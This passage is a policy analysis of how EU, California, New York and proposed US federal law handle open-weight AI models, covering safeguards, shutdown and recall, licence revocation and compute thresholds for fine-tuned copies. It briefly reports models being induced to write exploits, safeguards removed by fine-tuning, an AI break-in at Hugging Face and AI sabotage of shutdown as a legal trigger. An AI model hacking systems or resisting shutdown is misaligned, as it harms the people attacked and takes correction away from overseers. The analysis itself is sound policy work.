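Safeguards are a much harder problem. The Code requires them to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks. It also tells developers to take their "release and distribution strategy" into account. The more natural reading of that phrase is that an open-weight developer has to do more, because the safeguards inside the model must work even if users remove its filters. A developer might instead read it as permission to do less, because it cannot force users to keep those filters. The Code's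 own examples, such as withholding the weights at first and giving access only to vetted users, support the stricter reading.

The Code allows a developer to release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, after leaving a margin for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that people manage to remove. Like SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, this rule could allow a developer to host a model but not to publish its weights. But under the Code, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must normally give the AI Office its report by the time of release, but it does not have to wait for approval.

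The duties can also outlast the developer's ability to act on them. Suppose somebody discovers, a year after release, a cheap way to make a published model much better at planning cyberattacks. The developer would have to update its report, reconsider whether the risk was acceptable and take appropriate measures. But it could do little about copies already downloaded beyond warning the authorities and publishing tools for defenders.

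It is unclear how long a developer must keep monitoring a model. Under the Code, monitoring can stop when the developer retires the model from the market, but the Commission's guidelines treat a model's use as part of its life. A developer could remove its download and stop monitoring while thousands of copies remained in use, but it would then have to argue that its wider duty to manage risks had also ended.

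### How Europe enforces these duties

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases, WSGR adds, the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that has published the model's weights could do this only in part. Other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive, govern compensation for people harmed by a model.

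Developers that put a model on the European market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The later deadline applies to Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI released on 5 August 2025.

The European Commission has also adopted a regulation on how it will evaluate models. The AI Act allows it to appoint independent experts and to request access to a model through a programming interface or its source code. Open weights make part of this easier because evaluators can download the published version. The Commission would still need the developer's cooperation to see internal test results or unpublished versions.

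So far the AI Office has used its new powers cautiously, and it has said it prefers to start with informal technical discussions. It first used the powers formally to request information from more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes that these requests were not findings that anyone had broken the law. They reveal little about how the Commission would treat an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody had removed.

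The AI Office may also lack the staff to supervise many developers closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain considered the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus, a law that delays other parts of the AI Act, does not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

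### California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a different approach. Senator Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

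These larger companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, though smaller companies' reports can omit the risk assessments. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

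Publishing weights counts as deploying a model under SB 53, because "deploying" includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The law has no exemption for open weights, but open-weight developers have little need for one, because they can write the framework and the transparency report before release, and the cybersecurity part of the framework covers only unreleased weights.

SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut down its model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53*, proposed that developers at least disclose whether they could shut down models under their control. An open-weight developer could easily have made this disclosure, since it covered only models the developer controlled. The final law omits this disclosure. It requires a framework to cover how the developer identifies and responds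 to critical safety incidents, but does not mention shutdown.

SB 53 also does not give California the power to forbid a release. The July version would have required a developer that released a catastrophically risky model to publish its reasons. The final law requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, and to follow its own published framework. A developer whose framework promised to monitor all uses of its models would violate that last requirement as soon as it published weights, so an open-weight developer needs to write separate commitments for the copies it hosts and the copies it gives away.

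The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For open weights, this would have raised much the same problem as section 22603(c) of SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced most of the text with rules modelled on SB 53. The amended law applies from January 2027 and uses the same 10^26 FLOP and $500 million thresholds. It drops the prohibition on risky releases and has no shutdown duty or exemption for open weights. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, which is faster than California requires, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

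Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed audits for California too, starting in 2030, but the final version of SB 53 left them out. Under the committee's proposal, auditors would only have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. Publishing weights doesn't make it harder to audit a developer's records and procedures, though it would make it impossible to confirm that safeguards were still in place on every copy.

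Preparing a framework need not be very expensive. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a public-domain template that covers risk assessment, safeguards, monitoring and reports. Most of the cost is in the testing that the template describes, which a company would still have to do.

### Which open-weight models are above the thresholds

At least one open-weight model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Researchers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token of training data, about two to process the token and four to learn from it. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold but well below the American one.

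Many open-weight models take far less computing to train because they use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is probably below the threshold too. Its chip time could not have reached 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. But H100 chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and the European Commission counts operations equally whatever their precision, so the theoretical maximum is about 1.5 × 10^25. OpenAI would have needed to run the chips at two-thirds of their maximum 8-bit speed throughout to cross the threshold, which is unlikely. It would also have to count computing used to generate any private synthetic training data, which could bring the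 total closer to the threshold.

The count for 2026 is more uncertain. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP after training on about 33 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 needed. It would pass the American threshold of 10^26 only after 330 trillion. More open-weight models have therefore probably crossed the European threshold by now, but the American one is much harder to reach with this design. Recent models such as Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open could be closer to the American threshold than this calculation suggests, especially if their developers spent heavily on post-training. A reliable figure would require the number of parameters used per token, the amount of training data and the computing used in later stages. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent even in developers' own estimates.

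Training compute can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. Under the Commission's rules, a developer that trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one does not have to count the compute used to train the larger one. The small model could be very capable and still fall below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could designate it as a systemic risk anyway, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would apply only if the developer had trained some other model above their threshold.

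| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Shutdown duty, release ban or open-weight exemption | Fit with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary general-purpose models | About 10^23 FLOP | Copyright policy and training summary; documentation unless exempt | Exemption from documentation for free and open-source models | Good: the developer can do almost everything before release |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security, documentation | No exemption; the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | Difficult: safeguards must resist modification, and recall cannot reach every copy |
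| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports within 15 days | None of the three | Good: mostly publication and reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | None of the three | Good, though the reporting deadline is shorter |

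## Can a model be shut down once its weights are public?

Nobody can shut down every copy of a model once its weights are public. Several parties can each stop some copies, and the developer is often not the best placed to do so. In June 2026 a US government order quickly took a model out of use when the developer had kept the weights. The same order would have achieved very little against a model that people had already downloaded.

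### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic had cut off every user, not only the foreign nationals whom the order covered. This included users on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, which offered Fable 5 by agreement with Anthropic.

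Anthropic could also bring the models back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. Anthropic could impose the new classifier on every user because every request passed through systems it controlled.

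The order was effective in practice even though its legal basis seems weak. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order restricted foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had long treated remote use of software as not an export, and had published three advisory opinions to that effect. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning but complied.

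### The same order against downloaded weights

Rozenshtein considers model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, because they are the technology itself. Controlling the weights would have helped the government very little with Fable 5, since they never left the servers. A developer that publishes weights hands over the technology, but the export rules exempt published material.

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), exempts unclassified technology or software from the export rules if it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on an open website. The rule about military-intelligence users covers only items subject to the export rules, so a letter to OpenAI about gpt-oss-120b, which anyone may download and pass on, would probably have no force under that rule. Commerce also cited a statutory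 power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and might argue that this power applies regardless of the exemption. It would then have to explain why its own regulations excluded the model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the exemption as a "plausible out" for Anthropic. That seems strained, because people could use Fable 5 but could not obtain the model. The exemption fits gpt-oss much better. It would fit an open-weight model less well if its licence prohibited users from passing the weights on, since the exemption requires unrestricted dissemination.

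Commerce could exclude weights from the exemption, as the regulation already does with certain files for making firearms, which remain under export control even after someone posts them online. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration later abandoned, took the opposite approach. It controlled the weights of some very advanced models but exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

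If Commerce removed the exemption and sent OpenAI the same letter about gpt-oss, OpenAI could delete its download page, stop running the model for customers and keep it from its foreign employees. But a company in Toronto that had already downloaded the file could keep using it. The letter would bind only OpenAI, so Commerce would also have to write to Hugging Face and every American cloud company that offered the model, or issue a general rule. It could threaten foreign companies with penalties for passing the weights on, but that would work mainly on companies with business in the United States.

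This limit mattered even in June. Anthropic tested Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series known for open weights, and found that it could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is correct, the order removed Fable 5 from hundreds of millions of users while an attacker could have got the same help from a model that could not be withdrawn by a letter to an American company.

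### Who can still stop a copy

Removing a model from hosting sites mainly stops casual users, and even a willing site would struggle to find every copy it holds. Software can recognise an exact duplicate by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But the fingerprint changes if someone converts the model to another format or fine-tunes it even slightly, so the site must rely on uploaders to say where their models came from. Anyone trying to evade a ban can leave that information out, use a foreign site or share the file directly.

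Cloud companies have more power over copies in use, since they can stop serving a model to their customers. But a customer can also rent just the machines and install the model on them, in which case the cloud company may not know which model is running. To enforce a ban, it would have to inspect its customers' work, including work unrelated to the banned model.

The shutdown duty for cluster operators in section 22604 of SB 1047 applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, more than 10^26 FLOP. One H100 chip, which is enough to run gpt-oss-120b, would take about 3,200 years at its rated speed to do that many operations, and 1,000 chips would take more than three years. A rule like this could interrupt somebody training a powerful new model or running a downloaded one at enormous scale, but it would miss nearly all ordinary use.

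Controls built into chips could work on private machines that other measures cannot reach. In one common proposal, a chip would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its digital permit. Such a chip could not easily be made to recognise a particular model, since running one language model involves much the same arithmetic as running another, so in practice the regulator would be disabling a computer rather than a model. Chips already in use have no such mechanism, and a system that could remotely disable new ones would be an attractive target for hackers. Congress has so far shown more interest in who may buy the chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter export controls on them. Such controls might keep some people from running large models, but they don't let anyone stop a model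 on a chip already sold.

The owner of a machine can turn off the copy of a model running on it, so the developer's lack of control is less serious when a model malfunctions. If a company's downloaded AI agent starts deleting the wrong files, the company can stop it without the developer's help, as long as the agent has not copied itself elsewhere. The developer's lack of control matters much more when the owner is deliberately using the model to cause harm.

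### Licences that developers cannot revoke

A developer might also try to stop other people from using their copies by withdrawing legal permission, if the licence allows it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets Meta terminate the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The Apache 2.0 licence, however, grants copyright permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Even where a developer can revoke a licence, a criminal group would not delete the model when told to, though a bank probably would.

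California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, made revoking licences a legal duty for some developers. It requires companies that make AI generators of images, video or audio to embed hidden labels in the output. It does not apply to text, so it does not cover gpt-oss. A company that licenses its generator must require licensees by contract to preserve the labelling. If it learns that a licensee has disabled the labels, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The law took effect in August 2026 with a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Public prosecutors can also ask a court to stop a licensee that keeps using the system after losing its licence, according to TechInformed.

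A developer that publishes an image generator under Apache 2.0 gives its users a permission it cannot take back. If a user removed the labels, SB 942 would require the developer to revoke that user's licence, which Apache 2.0 does not allow. The developer could avoid this conflict by using a custom licence with a termination clause, but it would then give up a standard open-source licence that businesses know and trust. At first, SB 942 covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, so few developers had this problem.

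SB 1000 removed that threshold. The bill passed the Senate by 33 votes to 1, and an Assembly committee considered it on 16 June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). GitHub, a large site for sharing software, joined other groups in objecting to the licence clause. Legislators had by then softened the clause so that it applied only to an "identifiable" licensee and did not require developers to monitor or investigate what licensees did. A developer whose users download its model anonymously would therefore rarely have a licence to revoke.

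The amendments did not resolve the conflict in cases where the developer knows the licensee. Suppose a well-known company removes the labels from an Apache-licensed image generator and announces it. Under the bill as it stood that summer, the developer would have had 72 hours to terminate the company's permission, and the company would have had to stop using the system and any modified version. The law can order the company to stop, whatever the licence allows, but it is much less clear how the developer could comply. The bill also moved the licence clause to a different subdivision without updating the enforcement section that cited it, which could have made the ban on licensees hard to enforce.

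Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September, and it took effect immediately. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) confirms that the million-user threshold is gone and that developers must embed labels where technically feasible. It does not cover the licence clause. If the final law kept the summer version of that clause, a hobbyist who publishes an image generator now has the same duty to revoke licences as a large company, though the hobbyist will rarely know who the users are.

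California's rules for hosting sites may matter more. From January 2027, sites that offer generative models for download must not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required labels. A site can obey this rule by removing the download, without having to revoke anyone's licence. The change to the threshold greatly increases the number of models the rule could affect, and a cautious site might remove some that comply. Federal legislation proposed in June 2026 would override parts of SB 942, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

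### What a European recall could achieve

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where the Commission considers this "necessary and appropriate". It can also ask the provider to comply with the Act's other duties or to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has uncovered. Before any such request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. The Act allows fines for providers that ignore a request.

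An open-weight developer could restrict or withdraw its model by removing the download and asking hosting sites to do the same, or by excluding the EU from its licence. A recall is meant to deal with copies that people already have. A manufacturer can ask customers to return a physical product, but returning a file achieves nothing if the sender keeps a copy.

The Act defines recall for AI systems, meaning finished products that contain a model, but not for models themselves. Recalling a system means taking any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or the disabling of its use. If the same idea applies to models, a developer could perhaps comply by making a serious effort, such as warning the public, contacting every business it knows to be using the model, asking hosts to remove it and terminating any licences it can. Thousands of copies might still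 be running. If the Commission insisted that every copy stop, no open-weight developer could comply, and the fine would in effect punish the decision to publish. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so the more lenient interpretation seems more likely, but no court has yet had to decide between the two.

National regulators in Europe can order a company to withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, even if the system is built on somebody else's open weights. If a German software company sold a medical product containing a recalled model, for instance, the regulator could deal directly with that company instead of relying on the model's developer. This would not help with a private copy that nobody was selling.

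### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require some companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites both the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models as reasons for the bill. Elsewhere, Lieu describes the June order as "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". His bill would instead give the Department of Homeland Security a standing power for such emergencies.

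The bill applies only to AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing, at US market prices for cloud computing. Many open-weight models are well below that. If renting an H100 cost $3 an hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $6 million. Meta reported roughly 31 million chip-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, or about $93 million at the same price. A somewhat larger open-weight model could therefore be covered.

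A company with duties under the bill is a "covered entity". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets three conditions, and a company must meet all of them:

- It operates the technology, or a system that incorporates it.
- It makes the technology available to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

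The department would have to require these companies to be able to do four things: stop the system from answering requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. All four are routine for a company that runs a model on its own servers. The first three would make little sense for a company that only offered the model as a file, because they concern continuing access to a running system.

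The table applies the three conditions to different companies, assuming that the model cost more than $100 million to train.

| Company | Operates the model | Makes it available in a listed way | Earned $500 million from it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that only publishes weights | Perhaps, for its own work | Only if a download counts | Very unlikely | Almost certainly not |
| Lab that publishes weights and sells hosted access | Yes | Yes | Possible for a popular model | Yes, if revenue is high enough |
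| Cloud company serving another lab's weights | Yes | Yes | Possible for a large host | Probably, if revenue is high enough |

A lab that only publishes weights might dispute the second condition but would rarely need to, because downloads are usually free and the bill counts only revenue from the technology. Meta's advertising revenue, for example, would not count just because Meta had given away a model. A lab could reach $500 million if cloud companies paid it very large licence fees, but few labs that publish weights have that kind of income.

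The second condition matters more because the revenue test could change. Although people often fetch weights through a programmatic interface, the stronger argument is that a download is not a "similar mechanism". Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Here those items are an interface and a hosted service, and in both the provider runs the model while the customer sends requests. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the provider. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the test as covering application programming interfaces and hosted services, and does not mention downloads.

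However, the bill requires the department to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, taking into account "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The department could use this instruction to exempt open-weight developers explicitly or to include them. If it included labs that only publish weights and required them to be able to stop every copy, they could comply only by not publishing. A lab planning a release could argue in court that this went beyond an update, but it could not be sure of winning. The bill exempts entities that offer a system for personal, academic or non-commercial use only, which would protect a research-only release but not one under Apache 2.0.

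For a lab that publishes weights and also sells hosted access, the difficulty is which copies a duty to "shut down" covers. The final version of SB 1047 covered only copies that the developer controlled. The federal bill has no such limit and refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity". The sensible interpretation is that this means the system the company itself operates, because the company has duties only if it meets the operating test. But a strict regulator could argue that a copy downloaded from OpenAI is still OpenAI's technology. A few words limiting the duty to copies the company controls would settle the matter. Without them, publishing weights would expose the lab to a risk that a company with only hosted models does not have.

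A cloud company that serves another lab's weights is a sensible target for the duty, because it can stop the copies on its servers. Whether the duty would cover it could depend on how the department counts its revenue. If twenty hosts each earned $30 million a year from the same open-weight model, none would have to maintain a shutdown capability for it, even though together they would earn $600 million. A host might also argue that the phrase "of such covered entity" excludes models it did not develop. That argument seems weak, because the definition refers to operating a technology, not creating it.

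The revenue test could also exclude new hosted models. If the department counted revenue separately for each model, a newly released model would have none from the previous year. The bill would then not have covered Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, although its suspension was one of the sponsors' main examples. Counting revenue from all of a company's covered models together would avoid this.

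Companies that violated the bill could face civil penalties of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. The department could issue these orders after a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or causing at least ten deaths through conduct its developer or operator did not intend. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. For a lab that could not comply, even the lower maximum would amount to $730 million a year. The department would have to consider good-faith efforts when setting a penalty, which might reduce the amount.

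The sponsors' examples suggest that they were not trying to stop companies from publishing weights. In August, Lieu argued that Congress should act that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The bill may not cover even that hacking, because it applies to incidents outside structured testing and the break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

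As of 26 November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it didn't pass by then, its supporters would have to introduce it again. By then Lieu will chair the House Democratic caucus and Democrats will hold the House majority, so the bill could well return with its definitions unchanged.

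## When does a modified copy become someone else's model?

A law that puts duties on a model's developer needs a rule for copies that other people have changed. Without a limit, the original developer is responsible for every later version, however much others have changed it. If any change creates a new model, a modifier too small to have duties of its own can end the original developer's responsibility, leaving nobody responsible for the result. SB 1047 and the European Commission's guidelines both set the limit by how much computing the modifier uses. This limit is fairly easy to identify, but a change that uses little computing can alter a model's risks more than one that uses a lot.

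### Where the line has been

In April 2024, an early version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's bill, treated every copy of a model as a derivative, whether or not it had been modified or combined with other software. Only an "entirely independently trained" model was not a derivative. Someone could have trained a downloaded model for ten times as long as its maker had, and the result would still have been a derivative. The bill's duties before training applied only to models that were not derivatives, so that person would have had none of them. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, a commentary on the early bill, gives the example of someone who starts from Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and concludes that safety would be Meta's problem.

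Under the California Legislature's draft of 5 June, a model stopped being a derivative once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing used to train the original. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed this change because the earlier text could have made anyone who published weights liable for unrelated models built on top of theirs. He argued that below 25 percent the original developer has done most of the work and should bear the consequences. That argument supports having a threshold, but it doesn't justify 25 percent in particular, because the original developer would have contributed more than half of the combined computing at any figure below 100 percent. At 25 percent, its share is 80 percent.

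Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP instead, and in August legislators added a cost condition. Under the Legislature's final text, fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the computing cost more than $10 million at market prices. As with the bill's main threshold, a state agency could later change the FLOP figure but not the dollar figure. Anyone whose fine-tuning met both conditions would have had all the duties of a developer. The original developer's safety protocol would still have had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

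The $10 million floor was a concession to people who build on open weights. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less would not be a developer and would have no obligations. The floor would not have mattered much at first, because 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost more than $70 million, going by Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 and a price of $3 per chip-hour. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz presumed that this cost would fall below $10 million by January 2027, after which the floor would have been the effective limit.

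The EU's AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a difference. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and otherwise a third of 10^23 FLOP.

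The new provider of a modified ordinary model has light duties. It must document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as the general rule, but the guidelines are much stricter about the most advanced models, those with systemic risk. Anyone who makes a large enough modification to one of these must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties of Article 55, because the Commission presumes that the modified model also has systemic risk.

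California's SB 53 has no separate test for modified copies. It adds the computing used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model would therefore probably need to use 10^26 FLOP of its own before it had any duties under the law.

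### Two fine-tunes of the same model

Suppose an open-weight model took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. An engineering company fine-tunes one copy with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of well over $10 million. A hobbyist fine-tunes another with 10^21 FLOP and weakens its safeguards.

| Test | Where the line falls for this model | The company's copy | The hobbyist's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Nowhere | Derivative | Derivative |
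| SB 1047, 5 June 2024: 25 percent | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Derivative | Derivative |
| SB 1047, final text | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million | New model | Derivative, on the intended reading |
| EU guidelines: one-third | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Derivative; the company does not become a provider | Derivative; the hobbyist does not become a provider |

The company used about 8 percent of the original compute, far below either percentage but above California's fixed figure. For any model that took more than 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, responsibility shifts to the modifier sooner under the fixed figure than under the 25 percent test, and the gap widens as models grow. For a 10^28 FLOP model, the fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is only 0.3 percent of the original compute. The European Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute when the model is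 larger, so a fixed threshold would apply to smaller and smaller changes.

Setting the threshold as a proportion of the original model's computing also has an odd result. The company has used five times the computing at which the AI Act presumes that a new model has systemic risk, yet it doesn't become a provider. But if the original developer had not disclosed how much computing the original took, and the company could not otherwise find out or estimate it, the substitute figure would apply. The threshold would then be about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^26, or sixty times lower, and the company would be a provider with the full safety duties.

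The original developer could realistically choose not to disclose its training compute. A modifier can estimate that figure from the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, but the published weights show only the number of parameters. The June draft of SB 1047 addressed this by requiring developers to give modifiers enough information to apply the 25 percent test. In Europe, the European Commission says the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities includes the compute used, but the Commission's list of what providers must give to companies that build on the model does not mention it.

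The hobbyist used one six-hundred-thousandth of the original compute. A single H100 chip running at its rated speed would need about 280 hours, costing less than $1,000 at $3 an hour, though perhaps a few times that in practice. Under all the tests, this copy still counts as the original developer's model, provided that SB 1047 is read as its sponsors understood it.

### The clause that lost the cheap fine-tunes

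Under the final text of SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a hobbyist's copy, which costs too little to be a derivative and far too little to be a new model. Cheaper chips might one day allow a fine-tune that uses more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP but costs less than $10 million, which would also be neither a derivative nor a new model. A fine-tune that used exactly 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $50 million would be both.

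This probably happened because the committee's June proposal had no dollar figure in either definition, and in August legislators added the same cost condition to both. The condition works in the definition of a new model, where it makes the threshold harder to meet. The definition of a derivative needed the reverse, so that a copy remained a derivative if the fine-tuning used too little computing or cost $10 million or less.

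Lawyers who summarised the bill disagreed about what the clause meant. Covington's lawyers, on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech, described a fine-tuned derivative as one that had used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which reverses the bill's wording. Another law firm, Pillsbury, listed a fine-tuned covered model as a derivative without mentioning any amount of compute. Pillsbury's description is closer to how the sponsors and Mowshowitz understood the bill.

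A court would probably have declined to read the clause literally, because that reading would have made the original developer responsible for somebody else's $12 million fine-tune but not for a $1,000 one, and it is hard to see why any legislator would want that. The literal reading would also have saved the developer less work than it seems, because the developer's tests still had to cover fine-tuning however much it cost. Even so, a company deciding whether to publish its weights would have faced one more uncertainty.

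### What computing does and doesn't measure

The European Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change a model significantly. That seems right, but a much smaller modification may do so too. The Assembly committee had already pointed out in 2024 that a model's behaviour can begin to change after a tiny amount of fine-tuning.

The hobbyist might well count as a provider under the Commission's underlying standard, because removing the refusals from a very capable model could significantly change its systemic risk. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could treat a particular hobbyist as a provider even below it. But the Commission's FAQ describes the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so the hobbyist would have little warning. If the Commission did this often, small modifiers could no longer tell in advance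 that they have no duties, which is the main advantage of a compute test.

There is a good argument for keeping the original developer responsible for cheap modifications to its model. Mowshowitz points out that it is easy to add safety precautions that make a model less useful and that anyone can undo. If undoing them ended the developer's responsibility, a company could publish a dangerous model with easily removed refusals and stop being responsible once someone removed them. The developer can also test a $1,000 modification itself before release, but it cannot test every modification on which someone else might spend $100 million.

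On this view, the amount of computing used in a modification is a rough guide to what the original developer could have foreseen. The Commission similarly shifts the safety duties to the modifier partly because it thinks the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk.

When the modifier has unusual data, the amount of compute used is a poor guide to what the original developer could have foreseen. A pharmaceutical company could spend a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a model on its unpublished experiments, and the model might learn things the original developer had no way to test for. Under all the compute tests, the result would still count as the original developer's model.

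### Changes that involve little or no training

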